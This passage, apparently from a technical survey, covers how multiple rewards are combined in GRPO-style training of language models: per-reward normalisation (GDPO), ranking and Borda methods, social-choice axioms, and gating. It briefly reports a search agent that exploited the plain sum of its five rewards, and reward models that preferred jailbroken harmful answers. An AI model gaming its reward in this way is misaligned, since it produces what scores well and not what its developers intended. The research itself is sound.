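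However, one of Liu and colleagues' examples does not work. They consider three answers that each meet one of two rewards, with scores of (1, 1, 0) on the first reward and (0, 0, 1) on the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives all three answers an advantage of zero, and the example is meant to show that GDPO does not. But normalising the first reward gives (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) and normalising the second gives (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41), which cancel exactly if the rewards have equal weights. The same thing happens whenever two yes-or-no rewards add up to the same total for every answer, because they then have the same spread and any difference between answers on one reward is reversed on the other. Their summary for the ICML conference has a similar problem. It describes an accurate but verbose answer and a brief but wrong one that GRPO scores equally. If those two answers are the whole group,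 GDPO also scores them equally.

Three rewards are enough to make the methods differ. Suppose four answers score (1, 0, 0, 0) on the first reward, (0, 1, 0, 0) on the second and (0, 0, 1, 1) on the third. Every answer again scores 1 on exactly one reward, so GRPO and Dr. GRPO give all four an advantage of zero. On each of the first two rewards, GDPO gives the successful answer +1.73 and the other three −0.58. On the third, it gives each success +1 and each failure −1. The first two answers therefore each get 1.73 − 0.58 − 1, or about +0.15, and the last two each get −0.58 − 0.58 + 1, or about −0.15. The model becomes more likely to produce the first two answers and less likely to produce the last two.

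Liu and colleagues say that in such cases GRPO loses information that GDPO keeps. A designer who gave the three rewards equal weight could reply that GRPO lost nothing, since these four answers are equally good under those weights. GDPO breaks the tie by its own rule, which counts a success for more if fewer of the other answers share it.

### What a rare success is worth

For a yes-or-no reward the rule has an exact form. If a share $p$ of the group succeeds, the reward's standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and dividing by it multiplies the difference between success and failure by

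$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The multiplier is 2 when half the answers succeed, about 2.3 when a quarter do and about 4.1 when one in sixteen does. This is appealing for difficult rewards, because if only one answer in sixteen solves the problem, that answer is the most useful one in the group and an easier reward should not outweigh it. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), which considers a single right-or-wrong reward, describes the division as an adaptive step size that makes updates larger where the reward varies little.

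The formula is symmetrical, though, so it amplifies a rare failure as much as a rare success. Suppose that in a group of sixteen answers, eight are correct and fifteen have the right format, and that the one with the wrong format is correct. That answer gets +1 for correctness and −3.87 for format, a total of −2.87. A wrong answer with the right format gets −1 and +0.26, a total of −0.74. Training would suppress the correct answer almost four times as strongly as each wrong one, whereas adding the raw rewards would give both answers a total of 1. The multiplier also rises again as the model comes close to mastering a reward and failures become rare.

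Dividing by a small spread also magnifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that under GRPO the minimum error in a prompt's estimated update is inversely proportional to the variance of its reward, other things being equal. A reward that one answer in sixteen earns has less than a quarter of the variance of a reward that half of them earn, so its minimum error is more than four times as large. Judges' marks are a further problem because they are seldom exactly equal. If a judge gives four answers 8.0, 8.0, 8.1 and 7.9, normalisation turns the marks into 0, 0, +1.41 and −1.41, just as it would with 8, 8, 10 and 6. Per-reward normalisation therefore gives a judge who sees almost no difference between the answers as much influence as any other, whereas a plain sum would give that judge almost none.

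On the other hand, weights can be more dependable when applied after normalisation than before it. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses groups in which every attempt fails at the main task, so that a small secondary reward supplies most of the remaining variation. GRPO's division then cancels the secondary reward's coefficient, much as it made a format error count as much as a wrong answer in the tool-calling example. GDPO applies its weights after the division, so the division doesn't cancel them. Equal weights in GDPO would still make the two errors in that example count equally, but weights of 6 and 1 would restore the designer's ratio, at least in groups like the two described there. A weight in GDPO sets how much one standard deviation of a reward is worth, though Liu and colleagues found in their mathematics experiments that halving the weight on length hardly changed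 the results.

### Tool calling and mathematics

Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool calling, using the correctness and format rewards described earlier. They trained two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four answers per prompt. They then tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, and averaged the results over five runs.

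| | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| Summed-reward GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| Summed-reward GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO's lead over GRPO is modest at both model sizes. The version that computes advantages as Dr. GRPO does, in the third row, scores a striking 0% on format. It reached about the same correctness reward as GDPO during training, so only the format suffered, probably because the correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward. Standard GRPO has the same imbalance, but when all the answers to a prompt are about equally correct, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges any remaining difference in format. A defender of summed rewards would want to remove this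 division as a distortion, yet it may be what taught the model the format. The comparison includes no run with a larger format reward, which that defender would try first, so it cannot show that normalising was necessary.

In the mathematics experiments both rewards were 0 or 1, so they already had the same range. An answer earned one point for being right and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition-level problems, with 16 answers per problem. Accuracy on AIME 2024, the hardest of their five tests, was as follows, with the share of answers over the length limit in brackets.

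| | Before training | Summed-reward GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

Training made answers much shorter, but it also made every model less accurate. The loss was smaller with GDPO (0.4 to 6.8 points) than with GRPO (5.2 to 9.1 points). Under both methods, the models learned the easier reward first. The smallest model's length score was almost perfect within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered more under GDPO than under GRPO, where it began to decline again after about 400 steps.

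Across all three models and five tests, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten of fifteen comparisons, less accurate in four and equal in one. It produced fewer overlong answers in all fifteen. The multiplier should have this effect, because it penalises an occasional long answer heavily once nearly every answer is within the limit. Liu and colleagues report five runs for tool calling but no repeat runs for mathematics, and several of the accuracy differences are below one percentage point.

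Zhu, Su and Liu proposed the same normalisation under a third name, MRN, in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026). They trained a model to identify aircraft, flowers and cars in photographs, with one reward for the right label and one for format. Per-reward normalisation improved accuracy over GRPO by 0.4 to 2.1 points in all six comparisons.

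### Equal say among moral theories

Philosophers had considered the same rule for deciding how to act when unsure which moral theory is true. One approach is to choose the action with the highest expected value across theories, weighting each theory by one's *credence*, or degree of belief, in it. But this requires a common scale, which a utilitarian's units of happiness and a Kantian's degrees of wrongness lack. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose that theories with equal credence should have "equal say", and tentatively argue that the best way to achieve this is to give their values equal variance.

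The most familiar alternative to equal variance sets every theory's best option to 1 and its worst to 0. The objection is that this gives too much influence to theories that sort nearly everything into two classes. Suppose Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism with upper and lower limits on value, and 1% in a theory on which every lie is absolutely wrong. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. On the 0-to-1 scale, the lie is as bad under the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the first, so her 1% credence outweighs the other 99% and she must not lie. Equal variance reduces the influence of such theories.

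They give two arguments for variance in particular. The first represents a theory as a point in space, with one coordinate for the value of each option. A theory that rates all options the same has no influence on the decision, so a theory's influence is measured by its distance from the nearest such point. With ordinary straight-line distance, this is proportional to the theory's standard deviation. Other measures of distance support other rules, including the 0-to-1 scale. The second argument is based on how much decisions improve, by a theory's own standards, when a tiny amount of credence is added to that theory. Only equal variance makes this improvement the same for every theory. Counting how often the decision changes, rather than how much it improves, leads to a different rule. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, by another participant in the project, is more pessimistic about the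 search for a principled method and says that "in a certain sense, this work failed".

Equal influence makes most sense when the developer doesn't know which source to believe, as with several judges of the same quality. It makes less sense for correctness and format, where the developer knows quite well which matters more. Fairness also seems a weak reason for it. MacAskill and colleagues consider the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and a reward for brevity has even less claim to fair treatment than a theory does.

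MacAskill and colleagues also distinguish two ways of applying the rule. A *narrow* method normalises within each decision, as MO-GRPO and GDPO do within each group. A *broad* method, which they prefer, normalises once across all the decisions that might arise. Only a broad method allows a theory to treat some decisions as more important than others. The fixed scales that Ichihara and colleagues took from older translation data are close to a broad method, and they performed almost as well.

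Narrow methods can also produce cyclic preferences. An example from MacAskill and colleagues applies directly to rewards. Three sources with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 score answers A, B and C.

| | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First source | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second source | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Third source | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In a group of two, normalisation reduces each reward to +1 for the answer it scores higher and −1 for the other. B then beats A with 0.7 of the weight, C beats B with 0.7, and A beats C with 0.6, so the answer that training reinforces depends on which pair the model samples. The weighted sum of the raw rewards gives A 0.9, B 1.0 and C 1.1, so C is always the best of the three.

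Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, adapted the broad version for agents that make a series of decisions. Each theory $i$ has a credence $C_i$ and an estimate $Q_i(s,a)$ of the total future value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The agent takes the action with the highest total

$$C_1 z_1 + C_2 z_2 + \dots \qquad \text{with} \qquad z_i = \frac{Q_i(s,a) - m_i(s)}{d_i}$$

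where $m_i(s)$ is theory $i$'s average over the available actions. To get $d_i$, they average the theory's variance over the situations the agent meets and take the square root. They call this *variance voting* and tested it on small simulations of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards one. They compared it with a scheme in which each theory spends a fixed budget of votes strategically. In a single decision under that scheme, the theory with more credence always got its way, however many people were on the track. Variance voting favoured diverting the trolley more as the number rose, and when a third option offered a compromise between the theories, it often chose it.

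It failed in another test, where the agent could also set off a "doomsday" that harms many people. Suppose there are ten people on the main track. Under a utilitarian theory, diverting the trolley scores −1, doing nothing −10 and doomsday −300. Under a theory that mainly forbids causing harm oneself, they score −1, 0 and −10. If the agent has 60% credence in the utilitarian theory and can only divert the trolley or do nothing, normalising over this one decision makes it divert the trolley. Adding doomsday raises the utilitarian standard deviation to about 139, which shrinks the normalised difference between diverting and doing nothing to 0.06. The other theory's standard deviation rises only to about 4.5, which leaves a difference of 0.22. The agent now does nothing and the trolley hits ten people, even though doomsday, the only option added, is the worst under both theories.

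## The case for counting rankings instead of scores

The doomsday option changed the agent's decision even though both theories ranked it last. A rule that uses only the order of the options avoids this. Suppose each theory gives two points to the option it ranks first, one to the second and none to the third, and the agent weights the points by its 60% and 40% credences. Diverting the trolley gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 points, doing nothing gets 1.4 and doomsday gets 0, so the agent still diverts. This is the *Borda count*, in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. Adding near-copies of a candidate can still change the result.

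The argument for applying such a rule to rewards starts from the reward model's training data, in which raters report which of two answers they prefer but not by how much. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue in *GOPO* that a reward model is therefore good at identifying the better answer but poor at estimating how much better it is. GRPO relies on the size of the differences anyway, so they propose keeping only the order.

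### Equal steps from best to worst

Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO) leaves the rest of GRPO unchanged and replaces the advantage. If $\rho_i$ is the rank of answer $i$, with 1 for the best, then

$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4(\rho_i - 1)}{G - 1}$$

GOPO always gives four answers +2, +0.67, −0.67 and −2, from best to worst. In an earlier example with totals of 10, 6, 5 and 5, GRPO suppressed the second-best answer because the best was so far ahead, but GOPO reinforces it. However, the formula has no rule for ties, so one of the two answers with 5 gets −0.67 and the other −2.

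Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on summarisation, chat and instruction following, with eight answers per prompt. GPT-5 compared the GOPO and GRPO models after the same number of training steps. For the largest model, GOPO won 52% to 61% of the summarisation comparisons and 46% to 59% of the chat comparisons, depending on the step and on how random the models' sampling was. GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps.

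That last result is weaker than it looks, because validation reward is the reward model's average score, and the argument for GOPO is that the size of those scores means little. GOPO also produces larger advantages. With eight answers, their mean square is 1.71, compared with 1 for GRPO, and Choi and colleagues connect the larger updates with faster training. Running GRPO with its advantages scaled up to match would show how much of the speed comes from ranking.

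### Asking a judge to compare

GOPO ranks answers by the scores a reward model gives each one separately. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead has a judge compare the answers directly. Its task is writing long research reports using web search, where absolute scores are hard to calibrate and often nearly equal.

In the simplest version, the method pairs eight answers to a prompt at random. The judge uses a rubric to pick a winner from each pair. Each winner gets a point, and the winners are paired again until one is left. The method runs up to eight of these tournaments, each with a new random draw. It then rescales the points to run from 0 to 1, adds 1 for correct format, and applies the GRPO formula to the resulting reward. In another version, the judge picks two winners from each group of four.

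Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and scored it on Deep Research Bench. They tried ten tournament settings. The settings' averages were calculated for this report from their results.

| | After 600 steps | After 1,100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with rubric scores | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| GDPO with rubric scores | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournament, average of ten settings | 47.1 | 51.8 |
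| Tournament, best setting | 52.3 | 55.1 |

The headline gain of 4.52 points compares the best tournament setting with the win rate over all pairs. GDPO finished slightly above the all-pairs win rate, and four of the ten tournament settings finished below GDPO. Picking the best of ten after seeing the benchmark results exaggerates the benefit, since the tournament settings beat GDPO by only about one point on average. The clearer result is that every method based on comparisons beat plain GRPO by the end.

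Qwen2.5-72B was the judge in both training and evaluation, so any bias in its judgments would count as quality. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to worry about this. The researchers took pairs of answers, rewrote the one a judge had liked less to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering, and asked the judge again. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared the two answers side by side, but in only 9% when it scored each separately. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 32% and 9%. When two answers followed their instructions equally well, judges declared a tie in 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, but gave them equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases when scoring them separately.

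These findings count against the premise that judges rank responses reliably, at least when they compare them directly. GOPO avoids this problem by ranking separate scores, but it then treats even a meaningless difference between two scores as a full step in rank.

### Ranking within the correct answers

If a program can check the result, a developer can let it separate right from wrong and use a ranking only for what remains. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, do this for questions about images, where a model often reaches the right answer by reasoning that doesn't support it. A judge sorts the correct answers into tiers by the quality of their reasoning. If there are $n$ correct answers, one that beats $b$ of the others and ties with $c$ gets

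$$\frac{b + c/2}{n-1}$$

An answer's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins, counting a tie as half a win. Jia and colleagues subtract the average win rate, which is always 0.5, and add the result to the 1 point for correctness. Correct answers therefore get between 0.5 and 1.5, and wrong ones get 0. A correct answer can still get a negative advantage if its reward is below the group's mean. If seven of eight answers are correct and the judge finds no ties, the mean reward is 0.875, and the three lowest-ranked correct answers fall below it.

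A model trained on correctness alone gave a right answer with reasoning that agreed with it 47.4% of the time. Adding a judge's separate scores for the reasoning raised this to 52.3%, and ranking the reasoning instead raised it to 54.7%. Most of the improvement came from judging the reasoning at all, and about a third came from ranking it.

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to software repair. The model being trained compares pairs of its own attempts that had the same test result and labels each preference slight, clear or strong. A weighted Bradley-Terry fit turns these comparisons into a small bonus that includes some information about how much better one attempt is than another. In the main experiments, only failed attempts receive the bonus, which lets the model learn from groups in which every attempt fails. Accuracy on SWE-bench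 Verified, a set of real programming issues, rose from 32.1% to 34.7% for a 14-billion-parameter model. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) also keeps the right-or-wrong score and uses ranks as a bounded correction to break ties.

### Why a win rate is a Borda count

Suppose $K$ sources each rank the same $G$ answers without ties, and source $k$ puts answer $i$ in place $\rho_k(i)$. That leaves $G - \rho_k(i)$ answers below it, which is the number of Borda points it gets from this source. If one of the other $G-1$ answers is drawn at random, the chance that source $k$ ranks $i$ above it is

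$$w_k(i) = \frac{G - \rho_k(i)}{G-1}$$

Averaging over the sources gives the mean win rate

$$W(i) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(i) = \frac{\mathrm{Borda}(i)}{K(G-1)}$$

The denominator is the same for every answer, so the mean win rate and the Borda count always put the answers in the same order. They also produce the same GRPO advantages, because rescaling the rewards doesn't change those advantages. GOPO's advantage for a single source is $4w_k(i) - 2$. Choi and colleagues rank by one reward model at a time, but if a developer ranked the answers by each source separately and averaged the GOPO advantages, the averages would order the answers by Borda count.

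In the next table, three judges score four answers out of ten, with Borda points in brackets.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 8 (3) | 7 (2) | 6 (1) | 5 (0) |
| Second judge | 7 (2) | 8 (3) | 6 (1) | 5 (0) |
| Third judge | 10 (3) | 1 (0) | 9 (2) | 2 (1) |
| Total | 25 (8) | 16 (5) | 21 (4) | 12 (1) |

Dividing the Borda totals by 9 gives mean win rates of 0.89, 0.56, 0.44 and 0.11. Summed-reward GRPO reinforces C and suppresses B, with advantages of +0.51 and −0.51, whereas averaging GOPO advantages reinforces B (+0.22) and suppresses C (−0.22). The third judge uses almost the whole scale, so its scores dominate the sum, but its rankings have the same weight as the other judges' in the Borda count.

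A knockout tournament is close to a Borda count but gives extra weight to the top of the ranking. If the judge is perfectly consistent and eight answers compete in pairs, the best answer earns three points per tournament. The second-best averages only 1.43, because it loses whenever it meets the best, sometimes in the first round.

### Preferences that run in cycles

A judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because a different quality stands out in each pair. Each answer then wins half its comparisons, so all three get an advantage of zero. No reward model that gives each answer a single score can represent this cycle. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) work through a case in which raters prefer each answer to the next one in the cycle two-thirds of the time. To match those rates, a Bradley-Terry model would have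 to score A above B, B above C and C above A, each by ln 2 (about 0.69), which is impossible.

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, use a preference model that can represent cycles. It places each answer at a point $(x, y)$ on each of several planes, and the score of answer $i$ against answer $j$ on one plane is

$$s(i,j) = y_i x_j - x_i y_j$$

Swapping the two answers reverses the sign of the score. Three answers spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 form a cycle in which each beats the next by 0.87. On each plane, the method averages an answer's scores against the rest of its group, which is close to a Borda count that weights each win by its size. It then normalises each plane separately, as GDPO does with rewards, and adds the results with weights that depend on the prompt.

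A group with one answer from each point of the cycle still gives every answer an advantage of zero. But if the model has produced A twice and B and C once each, C beats two answers and loses to one, while B beats one and loses to two. Training then reinforces C and suppresses B, which moves the model away from its most common answer.

This training gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-controlled win rate of 56.51% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended answers, compared with 41.92% for GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model. Cycles may have little to do with the difference, because the method also monitors whether one plane is starting to dominate and adjusts the weights when it does. When Umer and colleagues used the same kind of preference model with two older training algorithms, the win rates were lower than with the Bradley-Terry model.

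Another response to cycles is to aim for a mixture of answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes *maximal lotteries*, which are probability distributions over answers that no other distribution beats on average in pairwise votes. For the cycle above, the maximal lottery gives each answer a probability of one third.

### Reward-model training already counts votes

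A developer who adds up the scores from a learned reward model may unknowingly be using a Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to comparisons from raters who disagree ranks answers by Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give each answer any score.

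Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the argument. At the best fit, a small change in any answer's score no longer improves the fit. This requires the model to predict each answer's win rate correctly, so that

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \text{average over } z \text{ of } \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}$$

where Borda(y) is the average share of raters who prefer $y$ to another answer $z$. The right-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so an answer with a higher win rate must have a higher score.

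Counting rankings can order answers differently from averaging their value to the raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that can mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of its users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about a grant they can't get, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units on average. But only 20% of raters prefer the answer that mentions it, so that answer's fitted reward is ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, relative to leaving the grant out. Training on that reward teaches the chatbot not to mention the grant.

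The fitted scores put the answers in order of average utility if each rater's utility is the average utility plus random noise, the noise has the same distribution for every answer, and some mild further conditions hold. In the grant example, the disagreement is systematic because it depends on income.

The same thing happens when the comparisons come from different objectives. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which half the comparisons concern helpfulness and half harmlessness. They tested the models on *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on harmlessness. The mixture of comparisons determined the weight of safety against helpfulness, although nobody had chosen it. Raters who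 understand this have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

### When every rater agrees and the model does not

If every voter ranks D above C, a Borda count always gives D more points. Economists call this property *Pareto optimality*. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that even this property can fail for linear reward models, which score each answer by a weighted sum of its numerical features. The result covers a broad class of convex loss functions, including the Bradley-Terry one.

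The proof uses six answers, but four are enough to show the failure for Bradley-Terry. Let the features of A, B, C and D be (2, 1), (1, 1), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.001). Suppose 60% of raters weight the two features by 1 and 20, so they rank the answers A, B, D, C. The other 40% use weights of −1 and 0, so they rank them D, C, B, A. Both groups prefer D to C. Bradley-Terry fits one pair of weights to all these comparisons, and the best fit is about 0.19 and 0.12. These weights give C a score of 0 and D a score of about −0.002, so the model ranks C above D.

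The model makes this mistake because C and D have almost the same features. Correcting their order would hardly reduce the loss, and the same weights must also fit the larger differences involving A and B. A model that scored each answer separately would not need this compromise. Real reward models usually learn their features as well as their weights, but Halpern and colleagues cite later work by Hollender and Kraiczy that extends the failure to richer models. Ge and colleagues construct another rule, *Leximax Copeland subject to PO*, that does respect unanimity. Dong and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy achieve the same by reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss.

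### When training does follow majorities

Ge and colleagues also show that the same loss functions can violate *pairwise majority consistency*. This axiom requires the model to adopt the ranking given by majority votes on every pair, if those votes form a single ranking and the model can represent it. The Borda count also violates the axiom. Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, but the Borda scores are 6 for A, 7 for B and 2 for C. An unrestricted Bradley-Terry model therefore puts B first.

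Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that RLHF works in practice, despite violating such basic axioms, because developers usually collect only one label per comparison, so every recorded preference is all or nothing. They prove that a reward model trained on such data follows the pairwise majorities and ranks an answer first if it beats all the others. Merging several labels per comparison by majority vote before training has the same effect. In the example with five raters, merging leaves A with two wins, B with one and C with none, so A comes first. This is the *Copeland rule*, which ranks candidates by the number of pairwise contests they win.

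With one label per comparison, however, the "majority" is a single person. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, there is a 40% chance that the one asked prefers B, and the theorem then guarantees that the model follows that rater. Merging several labels reduces this risk but makes a 51% majority count as much as a 99% one. It also doesn't ensure that a linear model ranks A above B when every rater prefers A, since Ge and colleagues prove that no linear rule based only on majorities can do so.

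### What rankings leave out

The main objection to counting rankings is that it ignores how far apart the scores are. Suppose four medical answers score 9.0, 8.9, 8.8 and 0, the last because it recommends a fatal dose. GRPO gives the three good answers between +0.55 and +0.60 and the dangerous one −1.73. GOPO gives them +2, +0.67, −0.67 and −2, just as it would if the last answer had scored 8.7. It also discourages the third answer, even though that answer is good.

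Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make the same point about differences between prompts. One model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. Another is better by 0.2 units on each of two other prompts. The second model wins two comparisons out of three, although the first is better by 99.6 units overall. They prove that no training method can always find the best available model if it uses only information about which answer is better. GRPO shares some of this weakness because it divides by the standard deviation, but unlike GOPO it keeps the relative gaps within a group.

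Halpern and colleagues report a bound on how much average utility can be lost. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, where $\eta$ measures how sharply their choices respond to differences in utility. When $\eta$ is large, the best answer can have about $\eta$ times the average utility of the Borda winner, or possibly more. Much of this loss is unavoidable with ordinal data. If each rater makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a worst-case ratio below about $\eta/2$, which maximal lotteries achieve.

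Ignoring the size of score differences is sometimes an advantage. In the table of three judges, the third gave B only 1 out of 10. If that judge misread the answer, the Borda count helped by limiting that score's effect, but ranking B above C was a serious mistake if the judge was the only one to notice a fatal dose. Siththaranjan and colleagues similarly warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

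Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to measure the size of preferences directly. They asked five raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with a better one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. One rater would have paid 6.34 to replace an error message with a full explanation of data structures, while a slightly more informative definition of the nuclear family was valued at only 0.13 in another judgment. The raters said this took 6% to 10% longer than choosing an answer. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 55.92% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone, though it had the advantage of training on the same kind of number it had to predict.

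## The case for putting one reward first

A weighted sum of rewards assumes that a gain in one quality can make up for a loss in another, as does asking how much a rater would pay for a better answer. Some researchers object that this assumption fails for correctness and brevity. A wrong answer to a maths problem is no more useful for being short, so brevity should matter only when choosing between correct answers. If they are right, both raw and normalised sums are wrong, because a large enough lead in brevity can make up for an error under either.

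### How a wrong answer gets reinforced

Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, call this problem *advantage priority inversion*. They treat one reward as primary and the other as auxiliary, and compute an advantage for each. The usual methods then add the two:

$$A = A_{\mathrm{pri}} + \alpha A_{\mathrm{aux}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of the auxiliary reward. An inversion occurs when the two advantages have opposite signs and $\alpha|A_{\mathrm{aux}}|$ is larger than $|A_{\mathrm{pri}}|$. The total then has the sign of the auxiliary advantage, so training can reinforce an answer that did badly on the primary reward.

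Suppose a model gives four answers to a maths problem. A and B are correct but long, C is wrong and long, and D is wrong but short. Per-reward normalisation with equal weights gives them the following advantages.

| | Correctness | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (correct, long) | +1 | −0.58 | +0.42 |
| C (wrong, long) | −1 | −0.58 | −1.58 |
| D (wrong, short) | −1 | +1.73 | +0.73 |

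Training reinforces D more strongly than either correct answer. Summed-reward GRPO does only slightly better. The raw totals are 1, 1, 0 and 1, so D gets an advantage of +0.58, the same as A and B.

A larger weight on correctness helps, but no moderate weight is safe in every group. If correctness counts double, the raw totals become 2, 2, 0 and 1, and D falls below the mean. But in a group of sixteen with one correct long answer, one wrong short answer and fourteen wrong long ones, correctness would need at least 15 times the weight of brevity to keep the wrong short answer from getting a positive advantage.

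### Lower weights and conditional rewards

Liu and colleagues tested how well weights work in practice. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics as before, but kept the correctness weight at 1 and tried four weights on the reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. They then repeated the runs with a length reward that depended on correctness:

$$\tilde r_{\mathrm{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct and within the limit}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

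This is an example of *gating*, in which a secondary reward counts only when the primary reward reaches some threshold. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024 for three of the four weights, with the share of overlong answers in brackets. Before training, accuracy was 55.4% and 85.6% of answers were overlong.

| Length reward | Weight | Summed-reward GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungated | 1 | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
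| Ungated | 0.5 | 52.1% (2.3%) | 53.8% (0.8%) |
| Ungated | 0.25 | 53.3% (4.9%) | 54.7% (3.9%) |
| Gated | 1 | 53.3% (29.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |
| Gated | 0.5 | 56.5% (43.8%) | 57.7% (32.1%) |
| Gated | 0.25 | 56.8% (51.2%) | 57.7% (32.8%) |

Halving the weight on the ungated length reward hardly changed the share of overlong answers. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model learning the easier length reward first at any of these weights. Judging by the formulas, another possible reason is that when all the answers in a group are wrong, or all are correct, length is the only reward that varies, so any positive weight on it pushes the model towards shorter answers.

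Gating removes the inversion in the earlier example. None of the four answers is both correct and short, so all four length rewards are zero and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. More generally, a wrong answer now gets the lowest possible score on both rewards, so it can't be above the group's mean on either and never gets a positive advantage.

The experiment supports gating, though less clearly than a comparison at weight 1 suggests. At that weight, gating raised AIME accuracy by 4.6 points under GDPO and 3.1 under GRPO, but the model also wrote many more overlong answers. GRPO reached the same 53.3% accuracy without gating when the weight was 0.25, and only 4.9% of its answers were over the limit, compared with 29.2% for the gated run. The evidence is stronger for GDPO, because all its gated runs beat the original model's accuracy and no ungated run did under either method. Liu and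 colleagues did not try ungated weights below 0.25, so a very small weight might have matched gating.

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training on one or a few GPUs, describes a similar case. A search agent trained with five rewards learned to exploit their plain sum, so Verma gated the reward on correctness.

### What happens among the correct answers

A gate determines how a wrong answer compares with a correct one, but not how strongly the secondary reward acts among correct answers, where it can do harm. *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on the Metis-1.6 model, describes a reward of 1 for correct answers no longer than the median correct answer, 0.5 for longer correct ones and 0 for wrong ones. If 12 of 16 answers are correct, with six short and six long, the mean reward is 0.56. The six long answers fall below it, so training suppresses them even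 though they are correct. This happens whenever more than two thirds of the group is correct. The developers fixed this by raising any negative advantage of a correct answer to zero, so that short correct answers still gain and long ones lose nothing.

Normalisation makes the effect stronger. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, consider a group of eight correct answers, one of which has a length score 0.01 below the others. Correctness doesn't vary, so it contributes nothing, and GDPO enlarges the difference in length to a normalised score of −2.65. In a group with four correct short answers and four wrong ones, each wrong answer gets −2. (These figures use a standard deviation that divides by $G$; Leng and colleagues divide by $G-1$ and get −2.47 and −1.87.) GDPO therefore penalises the slightly longer correct answer more than it penalises a wrong answer in the other group.

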